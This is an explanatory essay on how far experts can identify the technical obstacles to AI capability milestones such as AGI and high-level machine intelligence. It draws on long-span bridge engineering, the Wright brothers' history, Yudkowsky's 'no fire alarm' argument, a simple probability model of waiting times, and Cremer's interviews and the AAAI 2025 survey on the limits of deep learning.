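# Expert judgement about the technical obstacles to AI capability milestones

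## What it means to name an obstacle to a goal

Researchers, company staff and professional forecasters regularly make claims about what current artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack and how long it will take to supply it. Officials use these claims when they set policy, investors when they place capital, and laboratories when they choose what to work on. It is unclear how far the claims can be trusted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US policy institute RAND, point out that experts have no track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI in particular. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has an account of how a machine could do everything people do. Engineers have such an account for bridges, so they can say what a longer one needs.

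A *capability milestone* is a stated task that an AI system can or cannot yet do, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or doing every human job. A *technical obstacle* is a specific missing technique, resource or piece of knowledge that is needed to reach the milestone. Law, cost and habit can also hold a technology back, sometimes for decades after it works, but they are a separate subject. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in products and when it affects the economy. By their account, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

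People who consult experts on a milestone tend to ask three questions at once: what is missing, how hard each missing piece is to get, and when someone will reach the goal. Experts often don't work out the date from their other two answers, even though it sounds as if they did, and they can answer one question well and another poorly.

### A longer bridge

The main cables of a suspension bridge have to carry their own weight as well as the deck. A longer span needs more cable, and the extra weight calls for thicker cable, which is heavier still. The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan had the longest span in the world in 2018, at 1,991 metres. *Theoretically optimal forms for very long-span bridges under gravity loading* (Fairclough, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) cites a consultant's figure that more than 90% of the cross-section of the Akashi Kaikyo's main cables carries the bridge's own weight,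 leaving the rest for traffic and other loads.

The quantity that matters is the stress σ a material can safely bear, divided by its weight per unit of volume, ρg. Take an ideal cable that thickens towards its ends, so that every part of it bears the same stress. Its span must stay below

π × σ / ρg.

Fairclough and colleagues use 500 megapascals and 80 kilonewtons per cubic metre for steel, which gives a maximum span of about 20 kilometres. As the span approaches that limit, the volume of steel needed grows without bound. Real suspension bridges fall well short of the ideal, and the paper cites an estimate that the practical limit for steel is below 5 kilometres. Since the limit is proportional to σ/ρg, a 10-kilometre suspension bridge needs a cable material at least twice as strong as steel for its weight.

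That last statement is a *named obstacle*, an obstacle stated precisely enough to check later whether it was real and whether someone overcame it. Engineers can make such a statement because they have an *understanding of the target*. They know what a finished solution must contain, so they can list and measure what is missing.

However, that statement depends on the bridge's design. Fairclough and colleagues computed which shapes would use the least material over very long spans, and found forms quite unlike the usual ones. Simplified versions with split towers could span much further with the same amount of material, though they would be challenging to build. Cable strength is therefore less of an obstacle to long bridges in general than to long suspension bridges of the familiar shape. Any obstacle that an expert names for one design may likewise be smaller for another, which matters in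 AI because designs change so often.

The engineers also address how hard the missing material would be to get. Lightweight composites and carbon nanotubes are candidates, but steel is cheap, plentiful and much harder to fracture, and Fairclough and colleagues expect it to remain dominant for the foreseeable future.

Knowledge of steel is not enough to predict when a bridge will be built, because the date also depends on when a government decides to pay for it. Planners in Italy, Norway and Indonesia have developed proposals for spans of more than 3 kilometres, and these face economic and political difficulties as well as technical ones.

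One can also estimate a date without knowing anything about steel. The record span has doubled roughly every 50 years since the Union Bridge of 1820, which spanned 137 metres. Continuing that curve from Akashi Kaikyo, which opened in 1998, puts a span of 4 kilometres at around 2050. This method, *trend extrapolation*, predicts a future value by continuing a measured curve, and it doesn't require knowing how anyone will achieve each step. The estimate may well be right. But the same curve passes 5 kilometres, the practical limit for steel suspension bridges, in the 2060s, and nothing in the curve indicates that limit.

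### A machine that does every job

Surveys of AI researchers define the goal of machines doing human jobs as *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used a weaker definition, a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) kept the stricter wording and instructed respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

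These definitions describe an outcome, as "a bridge across the Strait of Gibraltar" does. But the bridge has a load to carry and a theory that converts the load into a requirement on the cable. HLMI has no equivalent of either. It includes no inventory of tasks, and there is no known quantity like σ/ρg that could be measured today and compared with a required value to find the shortfall. Even the outcome is less settled than it looks. The 2024 paper's survey asked some researchers about all tasks and others about all occupations. These ought to be nearly the same event, but the pooled dates came out about 70 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why.

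*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a looser term, for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The differing definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect include doing most economically valuable work, pursuing complex goals without human direction, automating AI research itself, and changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A list of what AI still lacks under one definition would not work for the others.

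Events in September 2026 showed that using the term "AGI" commits a speaker to little. At the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era, according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

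Researchers who deny that AGI is here disagree about what is missing. Musser (2026) interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Joscha Bach wants a system that learns far more from far less reading, while Ben Goertzel thinks a creative spark is missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, thinks that AGI came years ago, when machines acquired language. More evidence about the machines would not settle these disagreements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over whether an early model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the parties largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

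*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt at a specification. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it borrows a psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities. Its ten components, which include reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

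This is more precise, and it makes "not yet general" something one can check, but it still falls short of what the bridge engineer has. A zero for memory storage identifies a missing ability, but not which technique would supply it or whether one technique would be enough. The choice of components also rests on the assumption that a machine must have the parts that psychologists find in people. And a perfect score would not settle the question about jobs, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and specialised economic know-how.

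### Milestones with a clear test

Narrower milestones avoid much of this trouble, because people who disagree about one can still agree on what would prove one of them wrong. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues lists 32 of them. They include a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, a machine that folds laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and a machine that matches the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The later survey also defines a milestone as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

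A goal can have a clear test without anyone knowing what is needed to pass it, and this is often true of the goals in AI forecasts. For the robot race, an engineer could at least begin to list the obstacles, such as battery energy per kilogram, motor power and balance on uneven ground. The Putnam problems had known solutions and a known marking scheme, but nobody could tell from these which technique a machine of 2016 lacked.

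Passing a clear test also does not settle whether a system has reached a vaguely defined goal such as AGI. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisation behind the test had cautioned that even a full score should not count as proof of AGI.

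Experts who do not understand a goal can still report *felt difficulty*, a sense that the goal is hard or far off, without saying what is missing. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes this state as "Well, I don't see how to do the thing", and argues that it feels much the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before. Someone in that state who says "fifty years" may be right, but not because of the feeling.

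How hard a problem feels can also distort an expert's estimate, even when the expert has named the obstacle correctly. Yudkowsky suggests that in machine learning, one graduate student can do in a week what the whole research community could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier. If that is roughly right, an expert who pictures doing the work with today's tools may overestimate how much work it will take.

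### Who the experts are

Several kinds of people count as experts here, and they know different things. Machine learning researchers build and test the systems, so they know which methods fail and how quickly earlier failures were overcome. Most published surveys question these researchers, though Grace and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that experts in AI research may lack skill in forecasting. Cognitive scientists study human intelligence, the one working example of general intelligence, and can say which human abilities a machine might need, but they usually know the engineering only second-hand. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal results first. They also have money and reputation at stake, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions of AGI come from their employers, each influenced by what the company's own model does best. Trained forecasters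 have little first-hand knowledge of any of this, but the best of them, called *superforecasters*, have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, usually on world affairs, and good *calibration*, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues doubt that calibration on short-term questions guarantees accuracy about an event without precedent.

### Three views

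Experts' different definitions and information do not explain all of their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. They disagree partly about how much anyone can know about a goal before it is reached, and there are three main views on that question.

One view is that experts cannot list the obstacles to a goal until it is close. Yudkowsky argues that the insight needed to write the list is unlikely to arrive before the problem is solved. A second view is that specialists can name real limits well in advance, even without a theory of the finished machine, because their daily work with AI systems shows them where the methods fail. A third view is that a forecast does not need a list of obstacles, because long-run progress is often regular even if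 single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, as Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 of computer hardware, genomics and solar energy.

Yudkowsky and the defenders of specialist knowledge disagree about whether researchers can understand part of a problem without understanding the rest. If they can, a researcher may correctly identify one necessary component while knowing nothing about the others, and that researcher's sense of difficulty may carry some information about how much work remains. Otherwise, the sense of difficulty mostly reflects the tools available at the time. Those who extrapolate trends can accept all of Yudkowsky's argument about lists of obstacles and still forecast a date, but they must assume that researchers will overcome the unknown obstacles ahead at about the same rate as they overcame the known ones. A specialist who believes that current methods have a hard limit will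 reject that assumption, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can tell whether it holds.

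## The view that experts cannot list what is missing until the goal is close

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is the best-known statement of this view. He argues that to know AGI is decades away, a person would need to know which advances are missing and how hard each one is to achieve. People without that knowledge can still name a date, but they have to base it on something other than a list of obstacles.

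Yudkowsky wrote the essay to persuade people not to put off work on AI safety until an unmistakable sign of AGI appeared, because he expected no such sign. He did not argue that AGI is near. He thought that the best forecasters of past inventions were probably those who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", both a day before the invention and decades before it. He doubted that people can often predict the timing of an invention confidently more than a year or two ahead.

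### Where the sense of distance comes from

Yudkowsky found that heads of AI laboratories and others who thought AGI was far off gave three main reasons in popular articles. They did not know how to build it with present technology, they found their current work extremely hard, and they saw every day how stupid AI systems still were. He argues that all three could be true even if AGI were close.

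Laboratories pay their best researchers to do things that are barely possible at the time. As the tools improve, the researchers move on to harder problems, so the work feels as hard as before. When such a researcher says that AGI is decades off, Yudkowsky suspects that the figure is an estimate of how long it would take with today's tools. He interprets Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy the same way.

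The other two reasons have a similar weakness. A researcher who won't believe AGI is close until he sees how to build it will be convinced only when the work is almost done, and one who waits for machines to stop seeming stupid will be convinced only when AGI exists.

The date of an invention also depends on the people who know most about it, while everyone else judges from what they know themselves. In France, according to Dayton History Books, belief in a successful flying machine was at its lowest until 1903, when the American engineer Octave Chanute spoke there about the Wright brothers' experiments. In October of that year, a *New York Times* editorial put the flying machine one to ten million years away, and the brothers flew 69 days later, in December.

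Yudkowsky warns that the milestones machines have already passed are also an unreliable guide to the remaining distance. People don't know how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some had expected that a machine would need real progress towards AGI to become world chess champion. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess with techniques of little use for anything else.

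Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, though two of them kept quiet. He asked the panel for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two answers, both more tentative than the earlier discussion. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs had recently got 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist felt confident that none would reach 80 or 90% within two years. That forecast still stood when Yudkowsky wrote, but a breakthrough a few months after the panel had made it seem less certain.

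Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can rule out AGI in the next ten years should be able to rule out much smaller advances in the next two, and should have examples ready. He concludes that most talk about the timing of AGI, near or far, is not based on any model of progress. As further evidence, he cites the 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which a change of wording greatly affected the answers.

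The story of the panel comes from Yudkowsky, who asked the question and does not name the panellists who answered. His question was also hard to answer. Any of the panellists could have said "a machine that does every job", but he asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires finding the exact limit of what is possible. A walker can be sure that a city 300 kilometres away is out of reach by nightfall without knowing which is the furthest village he could get to. The panellists' silence is therefore good evidence that they could not locate the limit, but much weaker evidence that they had no grounds for thinking AGI remote.

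### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The essay's first historical example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Yudkowsky uses Enrico Fermi's early doubts about nuclear energy to make the same point. The Wright story is probably true in outline, but the fifty-year figure is uncertain, and Wilbur knew far more about what was missing than the quotation suggests.

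The fifty-year figure comes from a speech by Wright, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, a collection of sayings, dates to 5 November 1908 in Paris. Wright admitted that he had said in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", and added that the shock of being wrong had kept him from making any predictions since. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, a chronology, confirms that the Aéro-Club de France gave him its gold medal at a banquet that day. The English wording of the speech varies between sources, with "impotence as a prophet" on Quotewise and "inability" in *Predictions*.

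Wilbur Wright also left a written account, which the magazine Flying dates to about a decade after the event. He recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but that "it would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered the remark as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" The web page *Not within a Thousand Years* compares the two memories and suggests that the phrase became more exaggerated as it was retold. Time quotes Wilbur himself as saying a version of the thousand-years remark. All these versions date from after the brothers had flown. Wilbur very likely said something gloomy in 1901, but "fifty years" cannot be treated as a recorded forecast.

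He had reason to be gloomy. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes the brothers' 1901 glider, which had almost twice the wing area of their previous one and a wing curve based on the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal's figures. The glider dived into the ground and produced much less lift than they had calculated. Their best glide covered 389 feet. Chanute assured them that nobody had done better, but they considered the season a failure and nearly gave up. They left for home on 22 August.

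Less than four weeks later, Wilbur gave a lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). He divided the difficulties of flight into three classes: building wings that can carry the machine, generating and applying the power to drive it, and balancing and steering it in the air. He considered the first two partly solved. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground but failed because nobody could balance and steer it. Once someone had worked out balance and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

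Wright had named this obstacle well before the lecture. In his first letter to Chanute, in 1900, he wrote that flight called for "skill rather than machinery". He credited Lilienthal, who died after a gliding accident in 1896, as the first to understand that balance was the first great problem of flight rather than the last.

Other engineers had named a different obstacle. Chanute, introducing the lecture, recalled that those who looked into flight soon decided the great difficulty was the lack of a light enough motor. That obstacle was also real, and it was measurable. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and by 1901 the figure had fallen to 10, but people still could not fly. An official who consulted the profession in 1890 would have heard about the motor from most engineers, and would have had no obvious way to tell that the obstacle Lilienthal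 named was more important.

Wright's own list also had a gap. He had counted wings as partly solved, while suspecting that Lilienthal's tables of lift were wrong. In the autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested dozens of model wings. By mid-December they had found that the tables were largely correct. The error was in Smeaton's coefficient, a number in the lift formula whose value engineers had accepted for almost 150 years. The brothers also found that Lilienthal's wing curve was inefficient, and that they had not allowed for the difference in proportions between his wings and theirs.

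The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts misjudge how far away a goal is much better than his claim that they cannot list what is missing until it is close. The best-informed person in the field was wrong by decades about when flight would come, but he could say what was missing, and he was mostly right. A defender of the view can reply that flight was close by 1901, so experts should have been able to produce a good list by then. However, Lilienthal understood the problem of balance at least seven years before anyone flew, and engineers had identified the weight of the motor as a problem in the 1880s. Parts of the list were available early, but nobody had a complete list that others had reason to trust.

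Wright did not really give up prediction, either. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), a letter written ten months before the Paris speech, he stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He based this on how little the French machines of 1907 had improved on one from 1906. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circuit of at least one kilometre in France, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The forecast may still be correct, because it specified "independently" and the French had learned about the Wrights' gliders from Chanute. Even so, Wright had trouble judging how soon other people would build an aeroplane, although he knew exactly how to build one himself.

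### Predicting an invention

Philosophers made a more general argument of this kind long before anyone applied it to AI. Karl Popper used it against theories that claim to predict the course of history. As Mises Wire summarises it, the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can rationally predict the future growth of knowledge, and so nobody can predict the future course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper defended on the grounds that if we could predict what people will know in the future, we would already know it, so it would not be future knowledge.

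Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and spokes, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because the prediction has to contain the concept.

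If the argument is right, a researcher in 2026 cannot say what new idea AGI still needs, because an idea that someone can already explain is not missing. At most, it still has to be built and tested. Any list of missing ideas must therefore leave out those that nobody has had yet, and a reader cannot tell how many there are.

However, the argument still allows someone to predict that people will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. A mathematician can expect someone to discover a new largest known prime within a few decades without knowing the number. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would learn to move heavy stones with much less effort, and could have put a date on it. Popper accepted that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction.

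It also allows experts to name obstacles, because an obstacle is different from its solution. The Stone Age forecaster could have watched a dragged stone and said that any better method would have to reduce the friction with the ground. That statement is specific and can be checked later, and the forecaster could make it without having thought of the wheel. The bridge engineer can likewise say how strong a new cable material must be without having invented it.

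For AGI, people find it harder to state requirements of this kind because they have only a description of the outcome. That is true of AI research today, but Popper's logic does not show that it must remain true until AGI is achieved. Nor does the logic show that AGI needs a radically new concept. It would not need one if more computing power and data were enough.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Yudkowsky writes that after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more we need, so we will know about as little as before. A simple calculation shows when this is true.

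Suppose researchers can list the four steps that remain before a goal is reached, and each step takes five years on average. The expected wait is 4 × 5 = 20 years, and it falls by five years after each step. Researchers can therefore use the list to tell how close the goal is.

Now suppose that nobody knows how many steps remain, and that each step has a one-in-four chance of being the last. The number of remaining steps N then follows a geometric distribution,

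P(N = k) = (3/4)^(k−1) × 1/4,

which has a mean of four. The expected wait is again 20 years. Researchers complete a step, and it turns out not to be the last. The next step still has a one-in-four chance of finishing the job, and so does each one after it. The expected number of remaining steps is still four, and the expected wait is still 20 years. It stays at 20 after every success until the one that ends the wait.

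The chance of an early finish also differs greatly between the two situations. The table assumes that a step is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long people have worked on it.

| Steps completed, goal not reached | Expected wait, four steps known | Chance of finishing within two years | Expected wait, number unknown | Chance of finishing within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 0.08% | 20 years | 9.5% |
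| 1 | 15 years | 0.8% | 20 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 10 years | 6% | 20 years | 9.5% |
| 3 | 5 years | 33% | 20 years | 9.5% |

Both forecasters would initially estimate twenty years. The one with a list of what is missing can almost rule out success within two years, while the other has to give it nearly a one-in-ten chance. The second forecaster's 80% range is close to "could be tomorrow, could be decades", running from about 2 years to about 46.

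The calculation also helps to defend experts whose forecasts look foolish afterwards. One reader answered Yudkowsky's essay with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. A person who says "twenty years" two years before a breakthrough may likewise have made no mistake, unless they said it with confidence.

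The expected wait stays constant only if the number of steps follows a geometric distribution. With other distributions, progress on an uncertain list can make the goal look further away. Suppose the goal takes either two steps or six, with equal probability. The mean is again four steps, or 20 years. After one success, either one or five steps remain, and the expected wait falls to 15 years. If the second success does not reach the goal, the total must be six, so four steps remain and the expected wait rises back to 20 years.

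Nobody knows the chance that the next step towards AGI is the last, or how long a step takes, so the calculation cannot give a date. It does show that a forecaster who doesn't know how many obstacles remain should give a wide range, and should not narrow it merely because AI has reached a few milestones.

### Forecasts of "decades" that were right

Famous wrong predictions are a poor sample of all predictions. People repeat Wright's remark because he flew two years later. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1822 that mechanical flight would need the help of some principle not yet generally known, and *Scientific American* said in 1860 that the problem had seemed to hold no promise of success in the existing state of knowledge. Few people cite these two passages, which are both in Great Aviation Quotes, because they were reasonable and flight was still more than forty years away. For most of history,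 people who predicted that humans would not soon fly were right. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1909 deposition, which appears in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, that people used flight as "the standard of impossibility".

A forecast that something is far off will eventually be wrong if people keep repeating it until the thing happens. Someone who said once a year from 1804 to 1903 that powered flight would not arrive within fifty years would have been right the first 50 times and wrong the last 50. Someone who said "not within ten years" would have been right 90 times out of 100. But a collection of only the statements made just before the first flight would make both people look like hopeless forecasters.

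Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He grants that people who said flight was decades away happened to be right when it was, but he claims they would have said the same thing if it had been close. Testing this would require forecasts from comparable experts at many different times before the event, to see whether they said "decades" less often as it approached. A handful of anecdotes from the last few years before a success cannot show this.

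A lack of visible progress is also some evidence that a goal is far off, even for people outside the leading project. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be near, with a 20% chance of success each year, or remote, with a 2% chance. The probability that it is near falls from 50% to 45% after one year without success, and to 27% after five. One such year is weak evidence, but several together should change the forecast. The evidence is weaker if the leading group hides its results, as the Wrights did while they negotiated the sale of their aeroplane.

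The two-year question is just as hard for optimists. If asked for the most impressive feat that they are very confident somebody *will* achieve in the next two years, they might well have no answer either. Sir George Cayley, a pioneer of aeronautics, felt "perfectly confident" in 1809 that flight would soon be a convenient way to travel. In his 1908 letter, Wright recalled that three aviation enthusiasts, Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber, had predicted two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the brothers' feats within three months.

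Yudkowsky accuses both sides of having no model, but he expected prominent researchers to err mainly towards caution. He guessed that saying AGI was ten years away might not become acceptable until very shortly before it arrived. Yet by September 2026 the president of OpenAI was already announcing the AGI era. People who don't know what obstacles remain have no more reason to be confident that AGI is close than that it is far away.

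## The view that specialists can name real limits

Otto Lilienthal understood that balance was the first problem of flight at least seven years before the first powered flight. People who trust specialists on AI think today's researchers can likewise identify obstacles to AGI before anyone builds it. Researchers who train and test AI systems see them fail, often in the same way each time, and sometimes find out why. They may know that a particular method will not reach general intelligence without a particular addition, even if they have no theory of general intelligence. If so, a forecast of AGI should begin with what these researchers know, because a date chosen without that knowledge is a guess.

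### From a failure to its cause

The case is most convincing when a specialist can explain a failure as well as report it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives an example from deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks that underlies most current AI. Deep-learning systems of the time did well on tests but made baffling errors on slightly unfamiliar material. One cause is *shortcut learning*. Training strengthens any statistical association that leads to right answers, even one that has nothing to do with the question. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the system may learn to detect grass and so miss a cow on a beach.

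Where an outsider sees an occasional stupid mistake, a specialist who knows its cause can predict which new photographs will produce another, take them, and check. Such a prediction is much stronger evidence than a sense that the problem is hard, because a test could prove it wrong within a week. Even so, Mitchell added that researchers did not fully understand where this brittleness comes from, and she argued that forecasts of human-level AI reflect people's biases and their poor understanding of intelligence. One can therefore trust specialists about a present limit without trusting their forecasts of when AI will reach human level.

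Specialists can also publish their lists of limits and review them later. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus revisited a magazine article he had written about five years earlier. He had said that deep learning lacked ways of representing causal relationships, such as those between diseases and symptoms. He had also expected it to struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling", and had seen no obvious way for it to draw logical inferences. He judged in 2018 that many of these concerns still held, despite major advances in speech recognition, translation and board games.

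Writing such a list is riskier than saying "fifty years", because others can check the items long before AGI arrives. However, Marcus judged the list himself, and the article did not specify what a system would have to do to prove him wrong, which left him a lot of room to interpret phrases like "struggle with abstract ideas".

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) explain why they prefer to ask experts about limits rather than dates. Surveys of dates show that experts disagree, but not why they disagree or what would change their minds, and nobody can tell which respondents are more accurate. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, recommends asking people what their training equips them to answer. Machine learning researchers can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists can say which important human capacities machines seem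 to lack.

### Forty limitations

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the University of Oxford, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. She asked them what prevented deep learning from reaching HLMI, which she defined more loosely than the surveys do, as performing like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Eight of the experts worked in machine learning and seven elsewhere in computer science. The other ten were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. They ranged from doctoral students to professors, and six worked in companies or institutes outside universities.

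Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer asked what deep learning would never be able to do, whether success at recognising images meant a network understood concepts, and why machines could not yet write the discussion section of a scientific paper. She also asked whether the interviewee saw limitations that others seemed to miss. She adapted the questions to each person's field, kept the answers anonymous and did not ask for predicted dates. She sought a range of views, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common any opinion was among researchers.

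The interviews produced 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone later restated the interview material as 34 very different abilities that deep learning had yet to achieve. Some could be tested directly, such as grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning and answering open-ended questions about a picture. Others concern how a system learns, for instance from few examples or continually as new data arrives. One of the more abstract items is *variable binding*, the ability to attach a symbol to something learned in order to reuse it elsewhere, much as algebra uses x. The list also includes conscious perception, which nobody has a way to test.

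Most of these are missing abilities rather than technical obstacles in the strict sense. "Scalability" is much closer to the bridge engineer's statement about cable. It means the ability to deal with new features of the world without needing disproportionately more data, model parameters and computing power. Researchers can measure how much more data a system needs for each addition, and whether a new method needs less. Anyone taking advice from such a list needs to separate the two kinds of item, because an ability like grammar can appear without warning when the method changes, as it soon did with large language models.

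Cremer acknowledged several weaknesses in the list. She kept each expert's own terminology, so some entries probably describe the same problem under two names, and experts seemed to mean different things by words such as "abstraction". The true number of limitations might be much smaller than 40, or larger, since the list leaves out any that nobody had noticed. The study could not establish how many of the limitations were real or how fundamental they were. She also warned against using the study for estimates more than a few years ahead, because the meaning of "deep learning", which her interviewees already disagreed about, would change.

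The overlap alone would make a simple forecast unreliable. Suppose each problem takes five years and researchers solve them one at a time. Forty separate problems would take 200 years to solve, but if experts had described the same five problems in eight ways each, the work would take 25 years.

One remedy is to work out which abilities depend on which. Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map in which an arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. Two abilities had the most outgoing arrows. The first was using symbol-like representations, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The second was flexible memory, which means storing knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, revise and reuse. They reasoned that a system without flexible memory could hardly learn from a changing stream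 of data, or plan when rewards come long after the actions that earn them.

Cremer and Whittlestone called these two abilities "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air, because progress on either might mean that many other advances would follow quickly. An official could watch two indicators instead of 34. People could also show that the map is wrong, for example by finding a system that reasons well by analogy without any flexible memory. But they drew the map without a panel of experts and presented it as one of many plausible maps.

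### One limitation, two readings

Cremer's most useful finding concerns the disagreement. She looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both cited, each in support of their own side, and found five. She treated them as open scientific questions:

- *Abstraction.* Do current neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- *Generalisation.* Should the networks' ability to generalise inspire optimism?
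- *Causal models.* Does a machine need compact models that explain what causes what, and can deep learning build them?
- *Emergence of planning.* Will a sufficiently complex environment be enough for a learning system to develop long-term planning?
- *Intervention.* Does a system have to learn by acting on a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

All 25 interviewees thought deep learning was useful, and all named limitations. The optimists were impressed by the performance of trained networks on test data. They pointed out how much progress had come from more data and computing power, and thought reasoning and planning might emerge as systems grew. They also believed trial and error could succeed without much theory. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute".

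The pessimists looked at the same networks and concluded that essential insights were missing. Many drew on what they knew of animal intelligence. They thought researchers might soon run out of easy applications, and that scaling up was infeasible or wasteful because each new feature required a disproportionate amount of data. They doubted that trial and error would achieve a goal as poorly defined as HLMI. One described the belief that progress would continue as "blind faith unsupported by facts".

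The two groups could agree that the networks were weak at grammar and still draw opposite conclusions. Pessimists took the weakness as a sign of a missing insight. Optimists replied either that deep learning would master grammar within its existing framework or that intelligence did not require grammar. Even an obvious limitation is therefore an obstacle to HLMI only if further work within the existing framework will not remove it and HLMI requires the missing ability. A specialist's daily experience is good evidence that a limitation exists. It is weaker evidence about what happens at a thousand times the scale, which nobody has yet experienced, and it provides little evidence about what HLMI requires.

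Cremer proposed that pessimists set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists then try to solve those tasks with deep learning. Researchers could, for instance, look for games that a machine can win only by planning, or test whether networks form more abstract representations when they have more computing power. Specialists' lists of obstacles mostly lack an agreed result that would count against them, and arrangements of this kind would provide one. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) included her five questions in a research agenda for the period to 2050.

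### The AAAI survey of 2025

Cremer spoke to 25 people. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, later put a related question to many more. For its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), it assembled 24 experienced researchers and surveyed the wider community. Of the 475 survey respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

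Most respondents (76%) thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report found that current systems had trouble with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of past episodes that people have. They also had large gaps in causal reasoning and in interaction with the physical world.

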